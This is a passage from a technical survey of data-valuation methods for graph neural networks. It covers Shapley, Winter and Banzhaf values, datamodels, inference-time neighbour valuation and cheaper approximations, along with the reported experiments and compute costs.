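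The three-node example shows how Shapley values relate to the earlier measures. Take $f(2)$ as the utility. It is 0 after training with no labels, 4/5 with only node 1's label, −1 with only node 3's, and 1/3 with both. Node 1's label contributes 4/5 if it is added first and 4/3 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 16/15. The Shapley value of node 3's label is −11/15. The two values add up to the prediction of 1/3, as the representer values 8/3 and −7/3 do, but each Shapley value is an average of changes measured by retraining.

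### Which orders make sense on a graph

Now whole nodes arrive one at a time, and the full graph is restored when the model predicts. If the unlabelled node 2 arrives first, as it does in a third of the orders, the model has no label to learn from and node 2 contributes zero. These zeros lower node 2's Shapley value to 0.07, compared with an average contribution of 0.10 over the remaining orders. Orders in which an unlabelled node arrives before any labelled one are therefore uninformative.

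The precedence-constrained Winter value of Chi and colleagues excludes such orders. It first splits each node into several players, one for each path by which the node's features reach a labelled node. These paths form a tree for each labelled node, with that node at the root, its neighbours below it and their neighbours below them. The original Winter value extends the Shapley value to players in nested groups, such as teams within a company. Here, an order must meet two constraints:

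- Level constraint: a player and everything below it in the tree arrive one after another, without interruption.
- Precedence constraint: a player arrives before everything below it.

The three-node example has four players, because node 2 counts once as a neighbour of node 1 and once as a neighbour of node 3. Only two of the 24 possible orders meet both constraints. The table gives the change in $f(2)$ as each player arrives.

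| Order | Node 1 | Node 2, for node 1 | Node 3 | Node 2, for node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1's tree first | 0.47 | 0.33 | −0.80 | 0.33 |
| Node 3's tree first | 1.33 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.20 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.16 | −0.80 | 0.07 |

Node 2's value is the sum of its two copies' values, 0.23, which is more than three times its ordinary Shapley value. The copies also give values for the edges, 0.16 for edge 1–2 and 0.07 for edge 2–3.

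On real networks, even the permitted orders are far too numerous to list. Chi and colleagues prove that traversing the trees depth-first, finishing each branch before starting the next, produces exactly the permitted orders, so random depth-first traversals can sample them. To reduce computation further, the method scores a fixed share of each node's branches as zero without training, because the last neighbours to arrive usually add little. It also uses SGC, for which the averaged features of finished trees never need recomputing. On Citeseer, skipping branches cut the number of trainings per order from 1,388 to 535. The 291 sampled orders still required about 156,000 trainings, which took 5.2 GPU hours.

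Data Shapley, the ordinary Shapley value applied to training data, took 8.0 GPU hours on Cora, compared with 4.3 for the Winter value. On Pubmed, Data Shapley took 80.1 hours and the Winter value took 7.8. Chi and colleagues stopped each run at about 120 hours. Data Shapley reached that limit on all three of the larger networks, and the Winter value reached it on one.

The experiments hid the test nodes during training. Removing the unlabelled nodes with the highest Winter values generally lowered accuracy more than removing those with the highest Data Shapley values. For labelled nodes, the two methods were about equal on most networks. Dropping either constraint made the results worse. On Cora, a model with only the most valuable 10% of edges reached 72.9% accuracy, compared with 71.3% with all edges. As with Chen and colleagues' edge deletions, part of this gain may come from using validation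 labels to choose the edges.

### The node-valuation study

Antonelli and Bojchevski compared valuation methods in the transductive setting. In their "train" setting, subsets leave out only labelled training nodes, and in the "all" setting they can leave out any node. Each has a "learning" version, which restores the missing nodes for prediction, and an "overall" version, which doesn't.

The study included leave-one-out, Data Shapley, the weighted Banzhaf value, the Winter value and a version of the Winter value with tuned shortcuts. It also included datamodels, which fit a linear model to predict utility from which nodes are present and use each node's coefficient as its value. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and no regularisation, these coefficients equal the Banzhaf values. Antonelli and Bojchevski did not test influence functions separately but used leave-one-out to represent them, because Chen and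 colleagues' estimates approximate it. The results therefore help assess the values that influence functions approximate, but not the error of the approximation.

The six main networks were Citeseer, Cora ML, PubMed, a physics network and two Amazon product networks, with 1,681 to 34,493 nodes each. The models were SGC, a GCN and an attention network. Every method except leave-one-out had a budget of 50,000 subsets. The utility was either test accuracy or the margin at a node, meaning the score of its correct class minus the highest other score.

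The main test removed up to 500 of the highest-valued nodes and retrained the model. Accuracy consistently fell most steeply when nodes were ranked by Datamodels or the weighted Banzhaf value. The tuned Winter value did worse than these two but better than Data Shapley. On the larger networks, leave-one-out and Data Shapley were hardly better than ranking nodes at random or by their number of links. Datamodels and the weighted Banzhaf value also did best on Texas and Wisconsin, two small web networks in which most links join different classes.

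Antonelli and Bojchevski attribute the difference to how many nodes' estimates use each training run. The Banzhaf estimate for a node is the average utility of the sampled subsets that contain it minus the average utility of those that don't, so every run is used in every node's estimate. In Data Shapley, each run is used only in the estimate for the node just added. For the 2,810 nodes of Cora ML, 50,000 runs give Data Shapley about 18 marginal contributions per node, while the weighted Banzhaf estimate for each node compares about 5,000 subsets that contain it with about 45,000 that don't.

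Data Shapley also starts from tiny subsets, in which the graph has almost no structure. Adding a random 10% of the nodes as context improved its results, so its poor performance is due more to this way of estimating Shapley values than to the values themselves. The comparison also favours the Banzhaf value on Cora ML, because Antonelli and Bojchevski chose $\alpha = 0.1$ using the same removal test. They kept that setting for the other networks, and the Banzhaf value still did better.

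The rankings agreed most between datamodels and the weighted Banzhaf value, as their mathematical relationship would suggest, and between the two versions of the Winter value. Datamodels and the Banzhaf value each gave largely the same top nodes whether or not the missing nodes were restored for prediction. The Winter rankings changed considerably, perhaps because Chi and colleagues designed the method for a setting without test nodes.

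The values show that nodes generally raise the margins of their own class and lower those of other classes, but a node in a large class matters less because many others have the same effect. When 14 of Cora ML's 140 training labels were corrupted, the values could also be used to find most of the wrong ones. For more than half of Cora ML's nodes, removing 15 or fewer well-chosen nodes caused a misclassification.

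These are the times for valuing all nodes with the GCN, on a cluster with 192 processor cores per machine:

| Method | Cora ML | PubMed | Amazon Computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 15 min | 1 h 28 min | 18 h 6 min |
| Data Shapley | 40 min | 2 h 20 min | 5 h 22 min |
| Weighted Banzhaf | 24 min | 2 h 57 min | 1 h 43 min |
| Datamodels | 57 min | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| Winter value, tuned | 18 min | 44 min | 28 min |

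Leave-one-out trains only 13,381 times on Amazon Computers, but it is the slowest method there because each run uses almost the whole graph, with nearly 500,000 edges. The Banzhaf runs use about a tenth of the nodes, so averaging over small subsets can take less time than removing nodes one by one. The whole study still took more than 2,500 compute hours. Values computed with SGC worked almost as well for the GCN and the attention network on Cora ML, so using SGC is one way to save time.

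### Valuing neighbours at prediction time

A company that serves predictions from a changing graph may want to know which neighbours help an already trained model. In *Shapley-Guided Utility Learning for Effective Graph Inference Data Valuation*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep the parameters fixed and add the test nodes' neighbours one at a time, requiring each new node to connect to those already present. The players are ordinary nodes instead of positions in trees, so the level constraint no longer applies.

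In the three-node example, $\theta$ stays at 1/6 and node 2 starts alone with a prediction of 0. If node 1 is added first, it raises the prediction to 1/3 and node 3 then contributes nothing. If node 3 is added first, each node contributes 1/6. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 1/4 for node 1 and 1/12 for node 3. The two nodes have equal feature influence on node 2, but their Shapley values differ because Shapley values depend on the features themselves.

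Accuracy would be the natural utility, but test nodes have no known labels. The method therefore learns a substitute on a validation graph with labels. It describes each set of neighbours by features that require no labels, such as the model's confidence, the similarity of linked nodes and their distance from the training data. The estimated utility is a weighted sum of these features. Since Shapley values are linear in the utility, a node's value is the same weighted sum of its Shapley values for the separate features:

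$$\hat\phi_i = \sum_k w_k \, \phi_i(\text{feature } k).$$

This makes it possible to fit the weights $w_k$ directly to the true Shapley values on the validation graph, without first learning to predict accuracy. Direct fitting gave better results in 10 of 14 combinations of dataset and model. It took about half a second and 16 megabytes of memory, while learning to predict accuracy used 29 to 116 megabytes. These figures exclude computing the Shapley values, but that requires only predictions, not retraining.

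Chi and colleagues report that, on seven networks, the method outperformed existing ways of estimating accuracy without labels. Their account of the removal tests is inconsistent. They define a better method as one whose chosen nodes lower accuracy faster when removed, but then credit their own method with keeping accuracy higher. The learned weights also depend on confidence meaning the same thing on the test graph as on the validation graph.

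### Fewer retrainings

When values must reflect training, most of the computation goes into retraining. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) explains that Data Shapley reduces this by no longer adding data in a given order once further additions barely matter. *Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also restricts the subsets for each test node to training nodes within its receptive field, and trains only once on any subset that several test nodes share. For a two-layer GCN on Cora, this cut the number of trainings from 28.2 million to 1.7 million and the running time from about 56 hours to 2.

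The restriction ignores a label's effect through shared parameters. In the three-node example, node 1 is outside node 3's receptive field, so it would get no value for the prediction at node 3. But removing node 1's label changes that prediction from 1/6 to −1/2, because all nodes share one parameter. Accordingly, local and global values were less correlated for the GCN than for a nearest-neighbour classifier. The local values still selected better training data in the experiments, probably because noise from retraining affected the global values more.

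*BANGS*, by Wang and colleagues, chooses which unlabelled nodes to label with a model's own predictions. The nodes with the most confident predictions often carry similar information, so the method uses Banzhaf values over small sets to account for overlap. It estimates each set's utility by spreading the current model's outputs across the graph. This is much faster than retraining, but the values can only be as accurate as that estimate of what the next model would learn.

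### Dependence on the performance measure

More computation can't determine which utility to use. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, valued the same data by accuracy and by F1, a score that balances false alarms against missed cases. On a credit dataset, the rank correlation between the two sets of Shapley values was −0.47, so points that ranked high under one utility tended to rank low under the other. For Banzhaf values, the correlation was 0.87. The Banzhaf value was more stable on seven of the eight datasets, but on the eighth its correlation was 0.40, against 0.67 for Shapley. None of the datasets was a graph.

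Shapley values also depend on the validation set. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) reports that small changes to this set, such as added noise, can markedly shift the Shapley values of a nearest-neighbour classifier.

A utility must also score subsets too small to train on sensibly. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, note that one software package ignores subsets of fewer than five examples by default, whatever the task. They show that such choices can move value between contributors without changing the final model, and that someone could search for a defensible utility that favours a chosen group. For 140 training nodes, subsets with fewer than five others carry 3.6% of the weight in a Shapley value and almost none in a Banzhaf value. But contributions to these subsets can be unusually large, since the first few labels make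 the most difference.

On a graph, even a large subset can lack any labels for a class. Cora ML has seven classes with 20 training labels each. If a subset keeps each node with probability 0.1, it has about a 60% chance of having no labels for at least one class, and a model trained on it can't learn that class. Much of a training node's value may come from being the only labeled node of its class in a subset. This could partly explain why Antonelli and Bojchevski found that training nodes of the same class affect other nodes in nearly the same way.
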